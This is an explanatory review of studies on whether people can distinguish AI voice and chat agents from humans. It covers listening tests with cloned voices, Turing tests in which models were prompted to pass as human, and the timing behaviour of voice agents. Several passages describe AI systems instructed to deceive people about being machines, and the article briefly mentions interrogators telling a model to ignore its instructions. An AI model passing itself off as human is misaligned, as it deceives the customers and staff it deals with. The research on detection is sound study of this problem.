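# Whether ordinary people can tell AI agents from humans in routine service interactions

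## How detection is measured and what counts as a service agent

An AI agent is software built on a generative model that holds a conversation and can take actions such as booking, selling or changing an account. Companies now use these agents to answer customers, make sales and collect payments, and customers can mistake many of them for human staff. How often this happens is hard to measure. People listening for a machine in a laboratory behave differently from people calling about a bill, and the percentage of correct answers is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the voices were machines.

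### Voice agents, chat agents and their work

A voice agent speaks and listens, usually over the telephone. A chat agent converses in text on a website, in an app or by message. One business may use both in a single transaction. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a freight system that negotiates prices with trucking firms on WhatsApp. If 30 minutes pass without a deal, a voice agent telephones the firm and continues negotiating with the same target price and ceiling.

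Most service work is routine. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms, such as returns and exchanges, flight changes and seat upgrades, billing queries and new phone plans. Many require the agent to check who is calling first, which can mean catching a name or email address spelled out over a bad line. Other agents work as receptionists. *AI Customer Service Shift* (ANI, 2026) reports figures from the vendor Upfirst, whose 503 AI receptionists took more than 450,000 incoming calls. Some could book appointments or transfer the caller. Sales also account for a large share of calls, at least in the vendor data reported in CNews' *Более половины звонков голосовых ИИ-агентов приходится на обзвон клиентов* (2026), where 54% of the voice agents' calls went to existing customers or to people who had just made an enquiry.

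All of these are companies' agents, which businesses use to deal with their customers. A customer's agent deals with businesses on the customer's behalf. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), Grok Bot phones businesses for paying subscribers, negotiates their bills and books their appointments. In these calls, the employee who answers may not realise that the caller is a machine.

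### Two ways to build a voice agent

Developers build voice agents in one of two ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model decides on a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. In a speech-to-speech system, one model takes in sound and produces sound, with no text in between. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a move in commercial systems from cascades to speech-to-speech, which cuts the delay and keeps information that a transcript loses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends cascades where a business wants to inspect the words before the customer hears them. OpenAI also offers a hybrid, GPT-Live, which can listen and talk at the same time while a separate text model does the reasoning and looks things up.

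The design affects detection mainly through timing. In human conversation, the most common gap between one speaker and the next is under 200 milliseconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same recorded Spanish lines to three agents and timed the replies from the listener's end. The median time to a substantive answer was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the two cascades and 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live. Consulting another program mid-call added about a second, whatever the design. In five of their 30 calls, the cascades also registered an "ok" spoken over the agent as agreement on the price, which GPT-Live did in none of its 15. A caller could notice these delays and errors only in a live conversation, and only by paying attention to them.

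### Three test situations

In a clip test, people listen to recordings and label each one human or AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most such tests use short clips without context, typically of neutral or scripted sentences. In a warned conversation, people talk or type with a partner they know may be a machine, and they can probe it, as in the Turing test. In an ordinary contact, a customer wants a refund or an engineer's visit, and nobody has raised the question of whether the other party is a human or an AI.

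A clip-test score could understate or overstate the rate at which customers would spot a voice agent. Clips leave out the delays and misheard interruptions that might give an agent away in a live call, which could make the score too low. But people listening to clips also have no errand to distract them from the voice, so they may detect agents that customers would miss.

The biggest difference is probably suspicion, which the instructions in a clip test create. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who studies lying, argues that people believe others by default and don't even think of doubting them unless something triggers it. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, extend this to identity, arguing that people ordinarily assume a fluent, responsive partner is human. Phone calls encourage this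 assumption. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, observe that someone who opens a chatbot's own website knows they are using a chatbot, whereas a caller to customer support hears only a voice and has no screen where a label could appear.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, argue that listening tests systematically overestimate people's ability to detect synthetic speech because they do not reproduce the conditions in which people normally hear it. That is plausible, though distraction alone may not explain much of the overestimate. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, had 30 people judge real and cloned newsreaders' voices, sometimes while also watching a stream of digits for a particular sequence. Accuracy was 66% with the second task and 68% without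 it, a difference well within chance. However, the second task was light (only 11 of the 30 found the work easier without it), and everyone knew that some voices were fake, so the study did not test how well people detect a fake voice when they have no reason to suspect one.

Warning participants that they may encounter AI can also lead them to see it where there is none. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told one group of viewers that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, a video that AI had altered to show someone else's face. Only 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

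Results from one medium also often fail to apply to another. In their text chats, Yan and colleagues found that people were less likely to call a partner AI if the partner was slow to reply. On the telephone, current AI agents reply more slowly than humans, so treating a slow reply as a sign of a human, which helps in chat, would mislead a caller. Detection skill does not seem to transfer either. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no significant relationship between people's success with faces and their success with voices, which is a reason for caution wherever the best available experiment used video.

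### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of AI agents or voices that people correctly call AI. The false alarm rate is the share of humans they wrongly call AI. Both are needed because a listener who always answers "AI" has a perfect hit rate without being able to tell the two apart.

Signal detection theory, which grew up around problems such as reading a radar screen, combines the two. Suppose that every voice leaves the listener with an impression of being more or less machine-like. Impressions of human voices scatter around one average and impressions of AI voices around another, in two overlapping bell curves. The listener says "AI" when the impression passes a certain threshold. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

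d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people answer "AI" equally often for AI and human voices, the two terms cancel and d′ is zero.

A hypothetical listener with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 35% has a d′ of about 0.9. This is because z(70%) is 0.52 and z(35%) is −0.39, so d′ is 0.52 + 0.39. That is better than chance, but modest. A listener with a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 84% of the time in a test with equal numbers of humans and machines.

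Researchers measure the tendency to favor one answer separately from the ability to tell AI from human. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) uses the standard formula for this tendency, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where a negative value means a leaning toward "AI". Some studies reverse the labels. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a hit is a human voice that the listener calls human. This reversal flips the sign of c but leaves d′, the measure of ability, unchanged, so the two kinds of study can be compared on d′ but not on hit rate.

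The experiment by Yan and colleagues shows why a hit rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. They placed undisclosed AI agents in three-person text chats as ordinary teammates, and only afterwards asked the 786 participants whether each teammate had been human or AI. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.117, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A computer classifier separated the two kinds of teammate with high accuracy, so the chats did contain usable clues, but participants relied on the wrong ones. The participants were volunteers on a group task, not customers, and the final question itself raised the possibility of AI, so the experiment is close to, but not the same as, an ordinary service contact.

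### When most callers are human

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of human and AI voices, but there is no reason to expect an equal split in daily life. The example below uses the same invented listener over 1,000 calls, first with half of them from AI agents and then with one in ten.

| | Half the calls from AI agents | One call in ten from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents judged "AI" | 350 of 500 | 70 of 100 |
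| Humans judged "AI" | 175 of 500 | 315 of 900 |
| Share of "AI" verdicts that are right | 67% | 18% |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of someone who always says "human" | 50% | 90% |

The listener's ability is the same in both columns, but in the second, more than four out of five "AI" verdicts are wrong because far more of the callers are human. Lewis and colleagues give the general rule, an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of AI among all callers, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the chance that an "AI" verdict is right is Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]. For a listener who is only guessing, H equals F and the expression reduces to p, so an "AI" verdict doesn't change the probability that the caller is AI.

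Raw accuracy does not show any of this. The person in the last row of the table detects nothing and still scores 90%. Research on lying had the same problem decades ago. People mostly believe what they hear, so they judge honest messages well and lies badly, and their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of each. Levine concludes that accuracy findings from one base rate do not generalise to another.

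The table assumes that the listener keeps the same threshold when AI callers become rare, but real people may not. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, studied identity document checks, where screeners are more likely to miss a fake when fakes are scarce. One suspected reason is that their threshold shifts. If the invented listener became cautious enough to mistake only 5% of humans for AI, the hit rate would fall to about 23% at the same d′ of 0.9, and about a third of the "AI" verdicts would be right.

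One call in ten is only an illustration, and the true share varies from line to line. Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, has put a voice agent on selected broadband fault calls, a small part of its call volume, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls*. On a line where an AI receptionist takes every call, p is 100% and an "AI" verdict cannot be wrong. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that their AI spending had risen 38%. But another Gartner (2026) survey found no statistically significant change in customers' use of company chatbots since 2022, so spending is a poor measure of how often people meet an agent.

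### Why people cannot report having been fooled

Asking customers whether they have ever mistaken an AI agent for a human misses the cases that matter most, because someone who took a voice agent for a clerk remembers talking to a clerk. Only customers who suspected at the time or found out later have anything to report.

Asking people whether they noticed an AI after telling them about it creates a different problem, because they may be reluctant to admit that they were fooled. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people each held a video call of about ten minutes with an animated AI agent that had been instructed to pass as human. The researchers then told them that their partner had been an AI system and asked how long they had taken to realise it. In response, 80.5% said that they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said that they never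 had. Many probably did notice quickly, since the faces moved oddly and the replies took 3.8 seconds on average. However, one participant who claimed to have needed more than five minutes also wrote that the clues had been there "from the very beginning". Nobody in the study spoke to a human partner, so there is no false alarm rate and d′ cannot be calculated.

A comparison group avoids both problems. Before mentioning fakes, Lewis and colleagues asked two groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary in five videos. Of those whose set included the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had watched only genuine videos. Without the second group, the 32.9% might have been mistaken for a detection rate.

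## Telling a synthetic voice from a human voice by ear

Most people do only moderately well at identifying synthetic voices in tests using audio clips, even though they are listening for them. When the synthetic voice copies a real person, they do little better than guessing.

### The largest test and its 2021 baseline

The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. Players heard one English clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked, and answered "real" or "fake". Half the clips were recordings of people, and the rest came from 138 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. After each answer, the game showed players whether they were right. Müller had run the same game in 2021, with 472 players and 13 systems.

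Players in the new study recognised 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in 2021. Accuracy on real recordings fell much more, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did in 2021, but have become more suspicious of all recordings.

The figures support the claim that players grew more suspicious, but not the claim that their ability held steady. More suspicious players catch more fakes but also call more real voices fake. The 2026 players called 36% of real voices fake. At that rate, players as able as the 2021 group should have caught about 80% of the fakes, but the 2026 players caught only 71%. The pooled percentages give a d′ (discriminability) of about 1.2 in 2021 and 0.9 in 2026, so the newer players were also worse at telling real voices from fake ones.

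The comparison is loose because the real recordings came from different collections in the two years, the players were volunteers who tended to be young, and the game presented harder fakes more often. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

Detection rates also differed widely between systems. Players caught about three-quarters of the fakes from older designs but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, the kind a business is most likely to buy. At the players' overall false alarm rate, 61.3% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.65.

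### Clones and generic voices

A company's agent could use a clone of a particular person's voice or a generic voice that imitates no one in particular, and the difference matters a lot to a listener.

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and UCL tested whether listeners could tell synthetic voices from human ones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in 2025 with data from October 2024. Fifty British listeners heard 40 human voices mixed with 40 generic voices from ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company. They judged 81% of the human voices and 41% of the generic ones to be human. Another 50 listeners heard the same human recordings mixed with clones of those speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech. They judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

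A third group heard all three kinds together. The clones again passed as human about as often as the real people did (70% and 72%), while the generic voices passed 39% of the time. The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in this test, but the percentages imply a value nearer 0.9.

These clips were unusually clean because the researchers had edited breaths and background noise out of both the human and the synthetic recordings, so listeners lost some cues that a raw recording might have offered. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) used less polished recordings, which 220 Americans had made of themselves at home or elsewhere, and ElevenLabs clones of each speaker. Its 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. The data predate 2025, and people may well do worse against a current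 system. A separate group of 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, they said yes about 80% of the time.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reused the Queen Mary voice clones and found them almost as hard to detect. Its 172 listeners, all aged 18 to 30, could play each clip only once, and 54% of their answers were correct.

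| Test | Listeners | AI voices called AI | Human voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's 2021 game, 13 systems | 472 | 73% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, generic voices | 50 | 59% | 81% | 1.3 |
| The same study, clones | 50 | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
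| *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, clones | 172 | 51% | 56% | 0.2 |

The first three d′ values are calculated from pooled percentages, and the others are averages across individual listeners, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Scam-call clips and a score below chance

Those clips all lacked a setting, but in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 American listeners heard the openings of 16 scam calls, such as a bank's warning about a compromised account or news of a lottery win. Half used synthetic voices, and the other half used recordings of two American men reading the same scripts. Mean accuracy was 37.5%, which the researchers concluded was reliably worse than random guessing.

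But they also report a d′ of about zero, which means listeners could not tell the voices apart, and guessing should give a score of 50% when half the clips are AI. Most of the gap arises because the researchers counted "uncertain" answers as wrong. Someone who answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5% on average. The clip-by-clip results imply that 11% to 21% of answers were "uncertain", and that listeners who chose a side were right 42% to 47% of the time, which is close to chance, perhaps slightly below it.

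The study is too small to settle whether the "slightly below" is real, and individual scores ran from 2 to 14 out of 16. A bigger problem than its size is that it used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one stilted reader could distort the results for several clips. The researchers also wrote "uh" and "um" into the scripts, so the men were performing their hesitations. The experiment shows that people struggled to sort these four voices in a realistic setting, but it does not provide a detection rate for scam calls.

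### Over the telephone

In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025), removing high-frequency sound did not significantly reduce listeners' ability to tell synthetic voices from human ones. The study filtered out nearly everything above 4,000 hertz for about half of its 118 listeners. A traditional telephone line also removes high frequencies, carrying only roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. This could make AI voices harder to detect on the phone, because synthetic speech tends to have less detail than human speech at the high frequencies that the line removes. The study's synthetic voices came from Google's WaveNet, an older system, and results may differ for newer voices.

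*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and the closest to a service call. Six commercial systems spoke 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service staff, and all the audio went through a simulated telephone channel. On each trial, listeners heard the customer's previous line and then two versions of the reply, one from the actor and one from a system. The 99 listeners who judged which version sounded more like a real person chose the system only 19% of the time, and none of the six systems matched the actors.

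Listeners did much better here than the clone studies would suggest, though choosing between two clips is easier than judging one. In standard signal detection theory, 81% correct on pairs corresponds to about 73% on single clips, or a d′ of about 1.2. Listeners still seem able to tell stock voices in late 2026 from human ones over the phone, at least when they can compare them with a person saying the same thing, which callers never can.

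The systems also read isolated lines with no knowledge of the conversation, a handicap that a speech-to-speech system might not have. Businesses also want more from a voice than for it to sound human. When Girard and colleagues asked another 100 listeners which agent they would rather talk to, the listeners chose the systems 36% of the time, and the most popular system tied with the actors.

### What listeners listen for

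Listeners give much the same reasons for their judgments across studies. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier experiments and sorted the reasons into recording artefacts, inflection, pronunciation and rhythm. People take hesitations, breaths, pauses and audible emotion as signs of a human. They suspect a machine when speech is flat or too smooth.

Those beliefs made sense when synthetic speech sounded even and had no breaths. Many current systems turn recordings of people into a sequence of short codes and learn to predict each code from the ones before it, much as a text model predicts words. Breaths and drops in pitch are part of the recordings, so the model can learn them along with the words. Müller and Choong's players caught 65.9% of the fakes from this family, a lower share than for any other kind except the commercial services.

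Scriptwriters can also add hesitations. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, every voice had the same "uh"s and "um"s, and listeners treated them as evidence of a person. One listener who mistook an AI clip for a person said it "sounded very natural and had imperfections". Listeners also marked down real men for sounding monotone.

Some of the cues listeners use are useless or misleading. When Girard and colleagues had listeners compare two synthetic voices, they were less likely to pick the one with more pauses between clauses as the more human, although people commonly name pauses as a human trait. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' two experiments mentioned background noise 79 times, but the measured noise made no significant difference to performance. Participants in Gohsen and colleagues' study disagreed about what a hoarse voice meant. Some called a clip fake because the news in it seemed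 implausible, even though the real and cloned newsreaders read identical text.

Listeners can also notice that a voice sounds off without recognising it as a machine. Erscoi and Kinnunen used three categories: authentic, partly synthetic and fully synthetic. Listeners gave the five fully synthetic clips the lowest marks for sound quality, yet the majority verdict was wrong on every one.

There is little evidence that any cue helps. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* asked listeners how much they had relied on each of eight cues. Those who relied on inflection called more voices human but were no more accurate. Only attention to breathing was associated with better accuracy, and the association was weak. This is strange because the study used the Queen Mary recordings, which had the breaths edited out. With eight cues tested, a result that strong would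 appear by chance about one time in eight.

Rhythm may be a better cue. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three listeners compared real recordings with synthetic versions of the same words. All three noticed that real speakers speed up and slow down within an utterance, while the clones mostly kept a steady pace. Three people are far too few to establish a cue, but rhythm takes time to show, and Barrington and colleagues found that accuracy rose with longer clips and with unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, but their study used clips averaging about five seconds, so it could not test that advice in a conversation.

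### Confidence and accuracy

Listeners' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged a voice correctly. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, listeners rated their confidence at 3.83 out of 5 when they were right about a voice and 3.74 when they were wrong. The researchers also measured how well each person's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices.

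Gohsen and colleagues found a weak link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.17 when people were doing a second task and 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they were only listening. People who gave the lowest possible confidence rating in the listening-only condition were still right 60% of the time.

It is harder to establish whether listeners are overconfident as well as unable to tell their good judgments from their bad ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 47% of the listeners were "very confident" about at least five of their 16 answers, which looks like overconfidence given the scores. But "very confident" has no percentage attached, and more than half said that their confidence declined as they went on. The studies do support the conclusion that a customer's certainty about a voice carries little information about whether it is human or synthetic.

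### Age, language and practice

Herrmann and Cui found that people aged 54 to 79 mistook synthetic voices for human ones more often than people aged 22 to 38 did, while the two groups judged human voices about equally well. The older group did worse with or without high frequencies in the speech, so hearing loss at those frequencies does not seem to fully explain the difference. In a second experiment with 161 people, those who were better at naming the emotion in a speaker's tone were also better at spotting AI voices, even after allowing for age and hearing. Part of the difficulty may come from how people process intonation.

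Other studies found no effect of age. Müller and Choong compared ages only up to 49, so their result is weak evidence about older customers. Barrington and colleagues included listeners as old as 77 and also found no difference, possibly because voice clones have fewer flaws for younger listeners to notice.

Language seems to have a limited effect on accuracy. Native English speakers had an advantage in the 2021 game but not in the 2026 one, and Müller and Choong cite earlier work that found similar accuracy in English and Mandarin. Accent more clearly affects whether listeners suspect a voice is synthetic than how well they can tell. The British listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* were more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent, and this tendency did not differ consistently between real and synthetic voices.

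Practice helps a little at best. Players of the online game scored 67.0% in their first five rounds, and those who went beyond 15 rounds scored 71.0%, with no further gain after about 20. Some of the improvement may come from weaker players quitting, since only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing at round 50. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also reports modest gains from short lessons in what to listen for.

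Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Their d′ for picking out human speech did not improve significantly, rising from 0.38 to 0.54. Their response bias changed much more. Yang and colleagues suggest that listeners may simply have become readier to answer "AI", because two-thirds of the training recordings were synthetic. Brain responses to human and AI speech differed after the training but not before, so the listeners' brains may have picked up a difference that the listeners could not yet use.

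### When a real voice sounds fake

A listener can miss an AI voice only if someone has made a convincing one, but a suspicious listener can mistake a human for an AI even on a line that no AI agent has ever used. This false alarm also harms a different person, the honest caller or member of staff whom the listener no longer believes.

In the Queen Mary experiments, good imitations made listeners doubt real human voices. Listeners called the same 40 human recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic and 62% of the time when the others were clones. The researchers collected both sets of answers on the same day.

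That suggests another explanation for the fall in Müller and Choong's game. Players in 2026 heard real recordings among more convincing fakes than players in 2021 did, which alone could have lowered their trust in the real ones. Society may also have grown more suspicious of recorded speech, as Müller and Choong argue, but the game can't separate the two effects because all its players were expecting fakes.

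Greater vigilance would help listeners catch more AI voices, but they would also mistake more human voices for AI. At the 2026 players' d′ of about 0.9, a listener who caught 90% of AI voices would also call nearly two-thirds of human voices AI. Müller and Choong therefore want public awareness campaigns to warn against excessive doubt as well as deepfakes.

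## Telling a machine from a person in conversation

A conversation gives people more to judge than a voice clip does. The other party has to understand a question, answer it in a suitable tone and know when to stop talking, and anyone who finds the answer odd can ask something else. In text chats, people have still done worse than chance at identifying a well-prompted machine, but they identified most of the machines when they listened to spoken conversations. That gap comes partly from the medium and partly from how researchers designed the tests.

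### The three-party Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two "witnesses", a person and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen released the first results as a preprint in 2025. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with a person and a language model side by side, then chose the one they thought was human. A typical chat had only eight messages.

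In a three-party Turing test, the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, whereas a customer has neither advantage.

The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people could spot a weak machine.

| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
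|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a human persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a human persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who could not tell the two chats apart would have picked the machine as the human half the time. The actual interrogators picked it 73% of the time (a d′ of about −0.9), so they were noticing a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. The same habit helped ELIZA, which some interrogators chose because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

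The students did better than the Prolific group, possibly because they could quiz each other about campus life. A customer and a call-centre clerk usually have much less in common, so the Prolific figures are probably a better guide to service calls.

### What the persona changed

The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave each one the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it.

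GPT-4o did badly because it played without a persona, so its 21% score is not a fair measure of the model. In an earlier two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making humanlike mistakes. He adds that they are better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

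The 73% is closer to a best case than an average. The researchers chose this persona and these two models because they had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. They also delayed each AI message according to its length, which prevented instant replies that might have given the machine away.

The results without a persona may be more relevant to customer service, because businesses are unlikely to make a billing agent act like a shy teenager, and a polite, well-informed agent is closer to what interrogators expected of an AI. Without the persona, the Prolific group still picked GPT-4.5 as the human 42% of the time and LLaMa 47% of the time, and neither figure was reliably below chance. These participants were actively looking for a machine and had a real person to compare it with.

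### Which questions helped

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because the models' training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on your face.

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the model to ignore its instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with. People also tended to be right when they said they had judged a witness by how it handled questions, such as whether it always asked one back, or had judged it human because it didn't know something any AI would know.

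Little of this would help a customer. Someone who wants a refund has no reason to type gibberish to what may be a human clerk. Ignorance is probably a weaker clue here too, since clerks and AI agents can both look up answers in the company's records.

Extra time made no clear difference. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game, which nearly tripled the number of messages. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so the drop from GPT-4.5's 76% could be due to the model or the longer chats. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, which had the same persona and the same kind of participant in both experiments. It fell from 65% to 56%, which is within the range of chance, so interrogators still could not reliably pick out the person.

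### Spoken conversations between strangers and assistants

Machines did much worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 volunteers in short studio conversations with nine speech-to-speech systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. In an online game, 397 players then listened to these recordings, mixed with conversations between two people, and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems human in 7% to 31% of trials, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese.

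The English figures seem to rest on few judgments, because players accepted about 70% of the real people as human across both languages, which is only possible if nearly all the judgments were of Chinese speech. In Chinese alone, the systems passed as human 10% to 23% of the time. The pooled results give a d′ of about 1.5, higher than in any of the clip tests in the previous section's table.

The voice alone does not explain this result. Li and colleagues also made conversations entirely from text-to-speech, using human-sounding scripts and voices cloned from the volunteers. Players took these for human 36% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.9. That was more often than for any of the nine systems, which had to produce their own side of the conversation. The text-to-speech programs may also have had better voices, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the script.

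To find out what gave the systems away, the researchers had 36 graduate students rate the conversations from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like) on 18 dimensions, in five groups:

- **Meaning and habits of speech**, such as memory, logic, pronunciation, vague wording and fillers like "um"
- **Delivery**, meaning rhythm, intonation, stress and sounds such as laughter
- **Traces of a body**, such as breathing, slurred sounds and accent
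- **Persona**, meaning excessive agreement and a bookish style
- **Emotion**, in both the words and the voice

The systems scored close to humans on memory, logic and pronunciation. They did badly on rhythm, stress, fillers and breathing, and their voices conveyed even less emotion than their words. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much. In one example from Li and colleagues, a system called a plan to spend five days in Korea "absolutely amazing".

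This diagnosis is weaker evidence than the players' verdicts. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the students' ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on the five-point scale. Those corrections may account for some of the gap between humans and machines. Excessive politeness may also be a poor clue in a service call, because human staff thank and apologise too, often from a script.

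### Does familiarity with AI help?

In the speech test, the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that detection depends more on experience than on demographics. But Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in either of their five-minute studies or in the 15-minute one.

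The scoring may explain much of the disagreement. About two-thirds of the recordings in the speech test had a machine as the second speaker, so a player who answered "machine" every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the least familiar group. People who know AI well may be quicker to suspect it, which would have raised their scores on this test. It would not raise them on the three-party test, because every game contains one human and one machine. Alternatively, people who often use voice assistants may learn how machines sound, which would help in speech but not in text.

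### How the recordings differ from a service call

The speech test differs from a service call in several ways, and they do not all push the detection rate in the same direction.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on detection, compared with a service call |
|---|---|
| Players knew that some speakers were machines | Raises it |
| Players overheard the conversation | Lowers it, because they could not ask questions, but also raises it, because they had no errand to distract them |
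| Recordings lasted 20 to 60 seconds | Probably lowers it, because a longer call gives an agent more chances to slip |
| Researchers evened out the pauses | Lowers it, because slow replies disappeared |
| Researchers removed many human conversations with interruptions | Lowers it, because the remaining humans sounded more like machines taking turns |
| Researchers removed conversations in which a system said it was AI | Lowers it |
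| The systems were general assistants from 2025 | Raises it, compared with a newer agent tuned for the job |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the shortest and longest recordings, so length may matter less than it seems. But none of the recordings lasted more than a minute, and a billing dispute can last much longer.

The choice of systems probably matters more. In most of the conversations that players judged, a facilitator had first read the system a short instruction giving it a role. Many were personal roles in which an assistant can easily sound wrong, such as a friend, a classmate or the volunteer's mother. A few were closer to service work, including a supermarket clerk, a food courier and a taxi driver. A call-centre agent has a narrower role, and its developers can test and adjust it for months.

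By contrast, the editing of pauses and interruptions made the machines' task easier by removing a problem that current voice systems still have.

### Pauses, interruptions and long answers

In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) tested how voice systems handle timing. They played one side of recorded casual conversations to each system and compared its behaviour with the other speaker's at the same moment.

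One set of moments consisted of pauses in the middle of someone's turn, when the listener had stayed silent. With their usual setting, which treats a short silence as the end of a turn, GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice stayed silent at no more than 2% of these pauses. GPT Realtime typically started speaking about one second after the pause began, Gemini after 2.7 seconds and Grok after 3.9. Since the typical pause lasted just under a second, most of these replies came after the speaker had started talking again. A customer who stops to look for an account number could easily end up talking over the agent.

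Developers can make a system wait longer before it speaks. GPT Realtime cut into fewer pauses with a more patient setting that also considers what the speaker has said, but it still spoke after nearly all of them, typically six seconds after the person had started talking again.

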